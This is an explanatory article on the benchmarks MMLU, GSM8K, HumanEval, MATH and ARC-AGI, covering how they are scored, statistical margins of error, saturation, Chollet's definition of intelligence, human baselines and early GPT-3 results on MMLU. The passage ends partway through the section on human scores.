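# MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, MATH and ARC-AGI: what each benchmark was built to separate, and how AI models came to pass it

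## What a benchmark score can separate

MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, MATH and ARC-AGI were published between 2019 and 2021 and became standard tests for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, MATH has problems from high-school competitions, GSM8K has grade-school word problems, and HumanEval has short programming exercises. ARC-AGI, originally called ARC, has puzzles on small coloured grids. The models of the time did poorly on all five. The best models now score close to the maximum on each, and researchers now use other tests to compare them.

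Each of the five benchmarks is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that a score usually means little by itself and makes sense mainly beside the scores of other models. This makes it different from a school mark, where 90% is good and 40% is poor. Any given benchmark can rank some models and not others.

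### How a model takes a test

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the predictions are wrong. For today's leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

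There are two main ways to get a pretrained model to do a particular task. Fine-tuning means training it further on examples of that task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, which changes its weights again. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts a few solved examples into the input (an English sentence with its French translation, say), adds an unsolved one at the end, and lets the model continue the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples because that was how many fitted into the model's input. The method is called "one-shot" with one example and "zero-shot" with only an instruction.

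A model trained on thousands of examples from a benchmark may have learned quirks of that data set, and Brown and colleagues warned that a nominally human-level score might then overstate how well the model does the underlying task. Few-shot prompting lowers this risk, though at the time it usually gave worse results. The score also depends on the prompt, even when the weights stay the same. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. A score therefore reflects both the model and its harness, which is the software and settings used to give it the test.

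Most of the five tests are simple to score, and MMLU is typical. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 a line naming the subject, up to five solved questions, the new question with its four options, and the word "Answer:". The model's answer was whichever letter, A, B, C or D, it assigned the highest probability. The researchers reported the percentage of answers that matched the key.

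### Floor, ceiling and the range between them

MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, and only the 175-billion version scored clearly above chance, at 43.9%. MMLU was too hard to show that the smaller versions differed in ability. On older, easier benchmarks, they started well above chance and improved more steadily with size.

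The same thing happens at the other end. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe both ends with one curve:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A model scores 50% when $C$ equals $D$. If $\alpha = 1$, a model one unit more capable scores 73%, a difference of 23 points. Two models four and five units above the benchmark's difficulty are also one unit apart, but they score 98.2% and 99.3%, a difference of only about one point.

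The formula runs from 0% to 100%, but multiple-choice tests start at the guessing rate, and errors in a benchmark can hold even a perfect model below 100%. The highest score that a test allows in practice is its ceiling. The formula also treats capability as a single number. Ho and colleagues admit that this is false, since some models are better at code and others at images, but the simplification does little harm here. They give examples of models that a benchmark score would hardly separate. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much the better model. OpenAI's o1 and o3, from 2024 and 2025, would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

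A benchmark's capability tier is the range of ability, between its floor and ceiling, in which it gives clearly different scores to different models. If the questions are all about equally hard, the curve is steep and the tier is narrow. Mixing easy and hard questions flattens the curve, so the benchmark covers more models but separates them less sharply. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) makes the related point that a single question is most informative about a model when its difficulty is close to the model's ability. A question that every model answers correctly adds the same point to every score, so it doesn't help rank them.

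A benchmark is saturated when the frontier models, the best of their day, score too high for it to separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the point where the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling, and it also gives a numerical index of saturation. If the top models are tied well below the ceiling, perhaps at 30%, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may still pull ahead. The definition doesn't require models to match humans, since models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another.

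### How large a gap has to be

"Statistically indistinguishable" has a fairly exact meaning here. Suppose that a model would answer a share $p$ of all possible questions of a certain kind correctly. The benchmark contains only $n$ of those questions, and another batch would have given a slightly different score. Each answer counts as 1 or 0, which has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ independent questions divides the variance by $n$, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

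$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, the measured score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. HumanEval has 164 problems. At 90% accuracy, its standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 164}$, or 2.3 percentage points, so the margin is about 4.6 points either way. MMLU's test set has 14,079 questions, so its margin at the same accuracy is only about 0.5 points.

The difference between two models' scores contains the noise of both. If their errors were unrelated, the margin on the difference would be about 6.5 points on HumanEval, or about 11 problems. It is usually smaller because models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so Miller recommends comparing the models question by question. When the correlation between their answers is 0.5, the margin falls back to 4.6 points. Even then, a two-point lead on HumanEval at this level is weak evidence that one model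 writes better code than another.

A benchmark with more questions can also separate models whose scores are closer to 100%. The two models at 98.2% and 99.3% are 1.1 points apart. With 164 questions, the margin of error on that difference is 2.4 points (treating the models' errors as unrelated), so the gap could be noise. With 14,079 questions, the margin is 0.3 points, so the gap is clear. Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated, though adding questions does not correct errors in the answer key.

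The formula gives a standard error of zero for a model that solves all 164 problems, as if its ability were known perfectly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that, with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 97.7% to 100% for 164 correct answers out of 164. MMLU is a large benchmark, but its smallest subjects have only 100 test questions each, so a 90% score in one of them has a margin of error of nearly six points. Questions that come in related groups, such as several about one passage, also provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Accounting for this tripled the standard error in one reading test that Miller examined.

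### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Before most of the five appeared, two earlier benchmarks already had little room left to measure improvement. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, combined nine existing tests of English sentence understanding. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable and, in several tests, whether one sentence follows from another. The overall score is a plain average over the tasks. The best system at launch scored 70.0, and by 24 May 2019 the record was 83.9. To estimate how much room was left, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, had people take the test. Their volunteers, paid non-experts given short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, averaged 87.1. In early July, some fifteen months after GLUE's launch, a model scored 88.4.

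Most of GLUE's creators were already working on its replacement. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and publicly called for others. They tested the candidates on people and on BERT, a strong model from Google, and rejected those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. The final benchmark had eight tasks. Their best BERT-based system averaged 71.5, against 89.8 for humans, and they expected the gap to be hard to close.

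The gap between models and humans on SuperGLUE nearly closed in five months. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports that Google's T5 reached 88.9 in October 2019. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score on 29 December 2020, with 89.9, according to *DeBERTa* (2020). So the common statement that models exhausted each benchmark "within about a year" is roughly right for GLUE, and right for SuperGLUE if a near-human score counts.

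DeBERTa's lead of 0.1 point is weak evidence that it outperforms people. One of the eight tasks has only 146 test questions, and at DeBERTa's score on it, sampling noise in that task alone can move the overall average by 0.4 points. The human scores are even less reliable. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found that on almost every SuperGLUE task, people had answered only a sample of the questions that the models answered, in one case 3% of them. They also found that pay on one task was as low as $3.60 an hour. On two tasks, people scored 100% and DeBERTa did not. Even so, the benchmark was no longer useful for ranking models. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that models had not passed people on every task, but suggested that SuperGLUE might soon need to be replaced by harder tests.

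SuperGLUE's designers wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve, so they excluded any that needed specialist knowledge, such as those using medical notes. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues instead collected questions that people have to study for. They argued that models were pretrained on thousands of books and all of Wikipedia, but that existing benchmarks tested hardly any of that material. Few-shot prompting made this approach practical because a new test no longer needed its own large training set.

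### The five tests in order of publication

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced ARC, had already proposed that every test task should be new to the test taker, so that neither study nor training data would help much. The other four tests draw on school, university or professional skills.

| Benchmark | Published | Task | An answer counts as correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | November 2019 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it | the output grid matches in every cell |
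| MMLU | September 2020 | Choose one of four answers to an exam question | the letter matches the key |
| MATH | March 2021 | Solve a competition problem | the final answer matches exactly, after standardised formatting |
| HumanEval | July 2021 | Write a short Python function | the program passes the problem's tests |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | Solve a grade-school word problem | the final number matches |

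MATH is harder than GSM8K, although it came out seven months earlier. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) drew its 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, while GSM8K needs only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Embedding Self-Correction as an Inherent Ability in Large Language Models* (2024) describes GSM8K as generally considered the less challenging of the two. ARC, the oldest benchmark, is hard to rank by school grade because it requires no schooling.

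## ARC in 2019: puzzles that cannot be studied for

François Chollet, a Google researcher who created the programming library Keras, published ARC in November 2019. In the accompanying paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that AI researchers wanted to learn about intelligence but were testing machines for skill, and that GLUE and SuperGLUE had this fault too.

### How to buy a skill

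Chollet argues that great skill at chess suggests intelligence in a person but not in a machine. A person has to learn chess, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but its skill came from knowledge that its engineers had written into the program. Neither the program nor the methods behind it were much use beyond similar board games.

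Developers can also produce skill with large amounts of data. A program could store a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and respond to a new situation with the move from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations it would play well, but it would be no better at any other game. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were conceptually similar. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which had trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of it opening to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

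Developers can train even for a benchmark that combines many tasks, such as GLUE or SuperGLUE, because they know all the tasks in advance. Ordinary IQ tests rely on people not having practised, but a programmer can study a type of puzzle, work out how to solve it and write the solution as code, so the program's score reflects the programmer's thinking. Chollet concluded that the tasks in a test of intelligence must be new both to the system and to the people who built it.

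He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Three things have to enter the calculation: the system's priors (the relevant knowledge it starts with), its experience (the relevant new information it receives while learning), and how far the final test departs from what it practised. Each task contributes roughly

$$\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

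and the measure is an average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much people value each one. If two systems become equally good at the same task, the one that knew less at the start and needed less practice is the more intelligent. The choice of range matters, since Chollet did not believe in intelligence that works equally well on everything. Even human intelligence is specialised, he argued. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but bad at finding the longest.

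### Generalization difficulty

The least familiar term in that fraction is generalization difficulty. Chollet defined it with algorithmic information theory, which measures how much information something contains by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For a given task,

$$GD = \frac{H(\mathit{Sol}\mid \mathit{TrainSol})}{H(\mathit{Sol})}$$

*Sol* is the shortest program that does well enough on the final test. *TrainSol* is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. $H(\mathit{Sol})$ is the length of the shortest program that writes out *Sol* from nothing, and $H(\mathit{Sol}\mid\mathit{TrainSol})$ is the length of the shortest program that writes it out when *TrainSol* is already available. If the first length is 1,000 bits and the second is 200, the difficulty is 0.2. A value of 0 means that the training solution already passes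 the test, so no generalization is needed. A value near 1 means that it hardly helps. (Chollet's wording calls the ratio the fraction that the training solution explains, but the formula gives the fraction that it leaves unexplained.)

He illustrated the idea with labelled points on a line. The training examples are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". A very short program that answers "true" for any number above zero fits both, but it fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The simplest rule that fits past examples may discard information needed for the next one.

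A second version of the formula takes into account the system's initial state as well as the training solution, in case developers have built the answer in. A system that starts with a complete solution faces a difficulty of about zero and earns almost no credit for solving the task.

No one can calculate a score with the formula, because $H$ is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program produces, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable function can even approximate $H$ to within a fixed distance for every input.

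Gurevich's second objection is that the measured difficulty depends on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes $H$ by no more than a constant, which theorists usually ignore, but the constant can be large enough to distort a ratio. Suppose that in one language the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is 100, which makes the difficulty 0.01. In a language where both programs are a million units longer, the fraction is 1,000,001 over 1,000,100, so the same task goes from trivial to almost maximally difficult. Fixing one language with very little built into it would remove this problem, but would not answer his first objection.

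Gurevich concludes that the mathematics inspires Chollet's approach but that the approach doesn't depend on it. That seems right, because ARC has no score for generalization difficulty. Chollet listed this first among ARC's weaknesses and hoped to estimate each task's difficulty later from how well people did on it. Gurevich also doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiently, and the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom he consulted, asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model was supposed to match. Chollet had said he was offering a definition that would help people build better tests, not the one true definition. A test of how well a system picks up unfamiliar rules can be informative even if "intelligence" isn't the best name for what it measures.

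### The test

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. It shares its initials with an older benchmark, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) presented in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* The older benchmark has 7,787 grade-school science questions, divided into an Easy Set and a Challenge Set. An "ARC-Challenge" score refers to that Challenge Set, not to Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. Chollet's benchmark later became ARC-AGI (for artificial general intelligence) to avoid such confusion, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025*. The 2019 version is now called ARC-AGI-1 because it has two successors.

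Each task in ARC has its own hidden rule. The test taker sees a few demonstrations, 3.3 on average, each pairing an input grid with the output grid that the rule produces. The test taker then gets a new input grid, or occasionally two or three, and has to construct the output for each, including its height and width, with every cell correct. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, in up to ten colours, and a typical one is about 9×10. The test taker has three attempts at each test input and is told only whether each attempt was correct. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

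Random guessing scores practically 0% under these rules, compared with 25% on MMLU. Even if a test taker knows that the answer is a 3×3 grid, there are a billion ways to colour it.

Chollet made 1,000 tasks: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 for private evaluation, which he kept secret so that no developer could prepare for them. The training tasks show what kind of puzzle to expect, but people can solve the puzzles without them. Competitions from 2020 to 2024 used a private set of only 100 tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-1*, a web page by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark. In mid-2024 the foundation added another 100 "semi-private" tasks for testing commercial models, which their owners don't release for offline testing. With 100 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

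The puzzles contain no words, no arrows or other learned symbols, and no pictures of real things. They do assume some knowledge, which Chollet wanted to state openly so that people and machines could start level. He took it from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what human infants are born understanding:

- Objects. Cells that touch or share a colour can form a single thing. It continues to exist when something covers part of it, and it can affect another thing by contact.
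- Goals. Some outputs look like the result of purposeful action, such as a line that finds its way around obstacles. Chollet thought this assumption useful but perhaps not strictly necessary.
- Numbers. Test takers may need to count, compare, sort, add or subtract, with quantities up to about ten.
- Geometry and topology. This covers lines, symmetry, rotation, changes of size, inside and outside, and copying or connecting shapes.

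Psychologists have not settled what infants know from birth, and Chollet admitted that his list might be wrong. The test may work as long as all adults share this knowledge. Chollet and colleagues now say, more cautiously, that children acquire it very early, typically before the age of four.

The score is crude compared with the definition. The test controls for experience by allowing only a few demonstrations per task, and for priors by requiring little knowledge. But the score doesn't measure how much a system already knew, or how many similar puzzles it had practised on. Chollet said that systems with more built-in knowledge than the list includes should not take the test, but the scoring rule cannot enforce that.

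### A small task, step by step

Here is a made-up task in the style of ARC, simpler than most. The digits stand for colours: 0 is the black background, 1 is blue, 2 is red and 3 is green.

```
Demonstration 1        Demonstration 2            Test

1 1 0 0  ->  1 1       1 0 1 0 1  ->  2 2 2       2 0 0 0 0  ->  ?
1 0 0 0      1 0       0 0 0 0 0                  2 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 2                0 2 2 2 0                  0 0 3 0 0
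0 0 0 0                0 0 0 0 0                  0 3 3 3 0
                       1 0 0 0 0                  0 0 0 0 0
```

In the first demonstration, the output is a copy of the blue shape. Several rules would produce it: copy the top-left 2×2 corner, whatever is blue, the most common colour, or the largest shape.

The second demonstration eliminates three of the four rules. The output is red, so the rule is not about blue, and the output doesn't come from the top-left corner. The rule can't be to copy the most common colour either, because that is blue, with four cells to red's three. The blue cells are scattered, while the red cells touch each other and form the largest single shape, so only "Copy the largest shape" fits both demonstrations.

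The test input contains three shapes: a red one with two cells, a blue one with one cell and a green one with four. Green has not appeared before, which doesn't matter to the rule. The last step is to cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the green shape. The first demonstration shows that background cells inside this rectangle stay in the output, because its bottom-right cell is black. The answer has two rows and three columns:

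```
0 3 0
3 3 3
```

The solution uses three items of Core Knowledge: touching cells form an object, objects can be compared by counting, and a shape keeps its form when it moves. It also illustrates generalization difficulty. A program given only the first demonstration might well produce the rule "copy the top-left corner", which is simpler than finding and comparing shapes. On the test input, that rule would give the wrong answer, a red column beside a black one.

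A program written for this task would be useless for the next, which might involve completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a diagonal line until it bounces off an obstacle. Chollet wrote most of the tasks by hand because, if a single program had generated them all, a developer could have reconstructed it and solved all the tasks at once.

### What ARC was meant to separate

Chollet distinguished several degrees of generalization. Local generalization is handling new examples of a familiar task, as when a system trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs can tell them apart in new ones. Broad generalization is handling a whole category of tasks, including ones the system's makers did not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would show this ability. ARC was designed to test for broad generalization by separating systems that can adapt to a new task from systems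 that rely on stored skill. The latter were supposed to score near zero, however much skill they had stored.

Chollet wrote in 2019 that, to the best of his knowledge, no existing machine learning technique could approach ARC, including deep learning. He suggested trying program synthesis instead. A developer would first write a small programming language whose basic operations reflect Core Knowledge, such as "find the objects" or "rotate". For each task, the system would then search for programs in that language that turn every demonstration input into its output, rank them by simplicity or likelihood, and submit the outputs of the top three. He expected a system that reached human level to be useful far outside the test, since people could teach it new jobs by showing it a few examples.

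He called these claims "highly speculative" and compared them to the old hope that a chess computer would reveal how people think. He also warned that ARC might have "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts" because it was small and some of its tasks overlapped in concept. He planned public competitions partly to expose such shortcuts.

The warning was justified. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the entries to the first competition, in 2020, together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs, although the best single entry solved only about 20%. So roughly half the tasks could be solved without much of the ability that ARC was meant to test. Chollet had also tried to prevent practice by choosing tasks that developers could not easily generate more of, but a language model can invent similar puzzles,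 solve them, check its answers and train on the results. In its report on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says it believes that leading models have had dense training of this kind, whether or not their developers intended it. By February 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 was above 96%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026).

ARC also can't show whether a system is much better at this kind of puzzle than very able people are. According to Chollet and colleagues, such people can solve more than 97% of the tasks without much effort, so a system that matched them would already be close to the maximum score.

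### How well people do

There is less evidence that people find ARC puzzles easy than the benchmark's reputation suggests, and different studies measured different things. That reputation depends on the contrast between machines that fail the puzzles and people who find them easy.

In 2019, Chollet had three people with high IQs try the tasks independently, and each task was solved by at least one of them. This showed that the tasks could be solved, but not how many an ordinary person would solve. Chollet said he still needed to collect that data. Two people later took the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every one. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that ARC-AGI-1 never had an official human baseline, measured under consistent conditions, for its hidden tasks.

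The largest study, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), used the public tasks and recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Most received five random tasks, so about ten to twelve people tried each task. They had up to three attempts at each task and drew their answers on a screen.

| Average share of tasks solved | Training tasks | Public evaluation tasks |
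|---|---|---|
| After one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| After two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| After three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |

An earlier study had found human accuracy of 83.8%, but it used only 40 of the training tasks. The evaluation tasks are clearly harder for people, and LeGris and colleagues could not establish why. Individual results also varied widely. On the evaluation tasks, about a third of participants solved every task they tried, and a sixth solved none.

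Some of those failures probably reflect effort more than ability. Participants received $10, plus a possible $1 bonus based on one randomly chosen task. Of the 946 people who were given evaluation tasks, 242 left incomplete data. The 64.2% average would fall to 55.9% if they had failed everything they skipped, and rise to 68.9% if they had solved it all. LeGris and colleagues describe their averages as what a paid online worker typically does at that rate of pay, and warn against reading them as a measure of what humans can do. Their result on what humans can do is much closer to Chollet's, since 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one participant, even though only about ten people had tried each.

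Differences in ability, motivation and working conditions are more likely than easier tasks to explain why the two private testers did so much better, since the private tasks have generally been harder for AI systems than the public evaluation tasks. With only two testers, it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed. Estimates of speed also differ. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* report gives an average of about 30 seconds for a person to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task. The online workers took more than six minutes per attempt on the evaluation tasks, including the time to draw the answer, and LeGris and colleagues estimated that they spent about a minute and a half of a successful attempt thinking.

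Comparisons between people and models therefore depend heavily on which human figure is used. Vahdati and colleagues list human performance on ARC-AGI-1 as 100%, which is true only of a group whose members pool their correct answers. The current rules allow two attempts instead of three, so 60.2% is the fairest crowd average to compare with a model's score on the public evaluation tasks. A model that solved 75% of those tasks would score well above the typical online worker but would miss about a hundred puzzles. Nearly all of those were solved by at least one of the ten or so people who tried them.

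## MMLU in 2020: school and professional knowledge

Dan Hendrycks of the University of California, Berkeley, and six colleagues published MMLU in September 2020. It largely tests what a model has learned, whereas ARC's puzzles require as little learned knowledge as possible.

By 2020, researchers had added tests of common sense to tests of language such as SuperGLUE. HellaSwag, for example, asks the model to pick the most plausible of four continuations of a short scene. Models were close to human level on several of these tests. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that the tests covered abilities almost every child has, but not the specialised material models see in pretraining. Most existing tests of factual knowledge stopped at grade-school subjects.

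Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted models to learn the material mainly by reading, as people do. A US law student can consult a 164-volume legal encyclopedia but has fewer than 5,000 multistate bar exam questions to practise on. MMLU therefore comes with only a handful of solved examples per subject. They chose multiple choice because researchers had no standard way to grade free text.

### The questions

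Students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. These included practice questions for US medical licensing exams and for the Graduate Record Examination, which many American graduate schools use for admission. Others came from university courses and material for readers of Oxford University Press books.

The 57 subjects fall into the humanities, the social sciences, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and "other", which includes medicine and business. Some subjects appear at more than one level. High School Psychology has questions like those in the Advanced Placement exams that American pupils take, while Professional Psychology uses practice questions for a licensing exam. Mathematics has elementary, high-school and college versions.

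Some questions need only a fact, such as the share of the world's one-year-olds who have had a vaccination. Others need a calculation as well. One College Biology question describes a cancer that affects one person in 400 and develops only in people with two copies of a gene variant. Test-takers must find the share of people who carry a single copy. Under the usual textbook assumptions, the variant's frequency $q$ satisfies $q^2 = 1/400$, so $q = 1/20$, and the share of carriers is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{20} \times \tfrac{19}{20} = \tfrac{38}{400}$. A student would work this out on paper, but GPT-3 had to choose a letter without writing out any steps.

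### From probabilities to a letter

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, but MMLU's original scoring method compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* notes that a model can therefore earn the point even if it would have written something else, such as "Zygote". The five solved questions in the prompt make that less likely, because they show that a letter should come next.

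Other researchers scored the same questions differently. HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University, required the model to write the correct letter. An early version of another popular testing tool compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original method, 63.7% with HELM's and 48.8% with the third. The scoring method could also change the ranking of models. LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by eight points with the original method but lost to it by four with the third. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, complained that developers' MMLU scores were hard to compare because they were often produced in inconsistent ways.

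### The first scores

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, whose sizes OpenAI had not stated. The research group EleutherAI later ran all four on other tests and compared their scores with those in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. The scores of the three smaller versions matched those of models much smaller than Hendrycks and colleagues had assumed these versions to be. This evidence of their sizes is indirect, but the matches are close.

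| Version | Parameters assumed for MMLU | Parameters estimated by EleutherAI | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2.7 billion | 350 million | 43.4% | 25.9% |
| Babbage | 6.7 billion | 1.3 billion | 54.5% | 24.9% |
| Curie | 13 billion | 6.7 billion | 68.5% | 26.0% |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 175 billion | 78.1% | 43.9% |

The largest GPT-3 model that scored near 25% probably had 6.7 billion parameters, not the 13 billion usually reported. If so, the jump to 43.9% came with a 26-fold increase in size, and nobody measured scores at the sizes in between.

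Random guessing scores 25% on both tests. The three smaller versions are 25 points apart on HellaSwag but only about one point apart on MMLU. HellaSwag could rank models by their grasp of everyday situations. MMLU was meant to separate models with specialised knowledge across many fields from models competent only in everyday language. In 2020, very few models had that specialised knowledge.

The format explains part of the contrast, though. To answer with a letter, a model has to match the letter to the option beside it, and weak models often can't. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) also tested models by comparing the probabilities of the answer texts, without letters. Pythia-1B, with a billion parameters, scored 31.1% on MMLU this way, and Pythia-6.7B scored 37.7%. Gu and colleagues also followed one model through its training. It stayed at chance on lettered questions until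 it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, although the other method had already revealed some knowledge. The scores of the smaller GPT-3 versions may therefore understate their knowledge.

Letters help stronger models on MMLU. In *Models Know Models Best* (2026), Lee, Jung and colleagues tested 22 newer models without solved examples, and the models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with answer texts. One reason, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), is that a model scoring each text separately cannot compare the options and may favour an answer just because its wording is common. On HellaSwag, where the options are natural continuations of a text, Lee and colleagues found that letters lowered the score from 70.8% to 34.4%. But format can't explain the whole difference between the two tests, since Pythia-6.7B scored 66.1%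 on HellaSwag without letters and only 37.7% on MMLU.

The best score at launch, 48.9%, came from UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 fine-tuned on other question-answering data sets. It had 11 billion parameters, a sixteenth as many as the largest GPT-3. Even the smallest UnifiedQA, with 60 million parameters, scored 29.3%, beating the three smaller versions of GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that both fine-tuning and model size improve performance. Fine-tuning probably helped partly by giving the models practice with this kind of question, since a 60-million-parameter model has little room for specialised knowledge.

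A score of 43.9% sounds like almost half the test, but guessing accounts for much of it. Suppose that a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Its score is then $k + (1-k)/4$. Solving for $k$, with everything in percent, gives

$$k = \frac{\text{score} - 25}{75} \times 100$$

For the largest GPT-3, $k$ is 25%, and for UnifiedQA it is 32%. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used the same kind of rescaling, with chance at zero and a perfect score at one. $k$ shouldn't be read as the share of answers that a model knows, because few guesses are completely blind. A model that could always rule out two of the four options, and then picked at random, would score 50%. Its $k$ would be one third, even though it was never sure of any answer.

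### Uneven knowledge and misplaced confidence

The largest GPT-3 model scored 69% on US Foreign Policy, its best subject, and 26% on College Chemistry, its worst. It averaged 50.4% in the social sciences and 36.7% in STEM. Nine of its ten weakest subjects were in STEM and relied on mathematics or calculation.

GPT-3 scored 47.4% on College Medicine and 35.0% on College Mathematics, but 29.9% on Elementary Mathematics, which people learn first. A subject can have as few as 100 questions, so the five-point gap between the two mathematics subjects could be noise, but the 17.5-point gap between medicine and elementary mathematics is larger than chance would normally produce.

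Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 learned facts more easily than procedures. It could complete the list of arithmetic operations in their standard order (parentheses, exponents, multiplication and so on), but gave 3 as the value of $(1+1)\times 2$.

GPT-3 also did badly on two verbal subjects, Professional Law and Moral Scenarios. This worried Hendrycks and colleagues, who thought future AI systems would need to understand what people approve and disapprove of. Each Moral Scenarios question describes two actions, and the options are the four possible combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong". Hendrycks and colleagues noted that this format considerably lowered UnifiedQA's score, so a low score on Moral Scenarios may reflect confusion about the format as well as about morals.

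The researchers also checked GPT-3's calibration, meaning whether its confidence matched its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that gives its chosen answers an average probability of 60% is right about 60% of the time. With no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3's average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. With five examples, the largest gap was 14 points. When asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, GPT-3 chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, which is 23 pairs.

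Some later language models were better calibrated. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that their largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions, including MMLU's. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples. Training the models further to be helpful assistants made it worse, but a simple adjustment to the output probabilities mostly restored it on several tests.

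### The human scores

Hendrycks and colleagues gave human scores of 34.5% for crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and about 89.8% for experts, but neither is a solid baseline.

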